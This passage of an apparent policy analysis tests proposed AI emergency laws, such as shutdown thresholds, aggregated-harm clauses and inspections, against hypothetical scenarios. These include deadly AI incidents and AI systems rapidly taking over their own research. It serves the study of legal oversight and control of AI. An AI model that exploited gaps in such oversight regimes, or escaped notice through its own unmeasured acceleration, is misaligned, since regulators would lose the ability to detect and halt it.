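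If three linked incidents killed a total of 40 people, at least one killed 14 or more, which is above the Kill Switch Act's threshold of 10 deaths. The developer could still deny that its system caused the deaths, or argue that the system did what its operator intended. The second argument is weak because the bill refers to conduct unintended by "a developer or operator", and the developer presumably did not intend that conduct.

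The FRONTIER Act's test concerns a single future incident. The past three incidents averaged about 13 deaths and $300 million, so the Secretary would have to explain why the next might be more than three times as bad. A trend could explain this, for instance if each incident had been twice as deadly as the last. Serious injuries also count, which could change the answer. The threshold in Anthropic's draft, as Stanciuc describes it, is the same size and raises the same doubt.

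Adding the incidents together isn't enough, because the totals of 40 deaths and $900 million each fall short of the usual thresholds. Gomez and colleagues had this problem with their own criteria, when two incidents scored fairly high in several categories of harm but not high enough in any one. The model clause also counts an "equivalent combination" of harms. Forty deaths are 80 percent of the casualty threshold and $900 million is 90 percent of the damage threshold, for a total of 170 percent. This method treats each casualty as equal to $20 million of damage, and a legislature should choose that rate deliberately. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had found and fixed the common cause.

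In the **sudden acceleration** scenario, nobody has been hurt, and nobody can describe how anyone would be hurt. The FRONTIER Act does not apply because it requires a foreseeable risk from a listed event. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident, and even then it may not cover a model that the developer keeps for its own research.

Anthropic's draft is harder to classify. Hashim reports that it includes a way to handle the risks of automated AI research, but the power to block a model depends on a foreseeable and imminent disaster. Anthropic has asked Congress to let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", but this case involves no deployment. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as saying that the company's ideas on pacing AI development are so new that it is still working out whether they can become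 policy language.

The case may soon be real. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks AI systems might fully take over their own improvement in 2027, according to Hashim. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a new model speeds up a company's research tenfold, and the dangerous abilities appear only after the company has put it to work. If officials waited for an identified path to harm, they would miss the period when acting was easiest. But shutting down the research at once would, in most versions of the scenario, stop something valuable on a hunch.

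The model clause lets officials send inspectors, but to notice the acceleration, they need to know the normal pace. Gomez and colleagues recommend a similar approach for slow, widespread harms, which is to agree on what to measure, establish a baseline, and respond to an abnormal change. Developers don't yet measure the speed of their research in a common way, so for this part of the clause to work, a legislature would have to require regular figures well before any emergency. If the inspectors found a path to severe harm, the Secretary could make the finding in subsection (b). If several developers sped up in the same month, the Secretary would need a separate inquiry for each, so a nationwide finding would be more useful.
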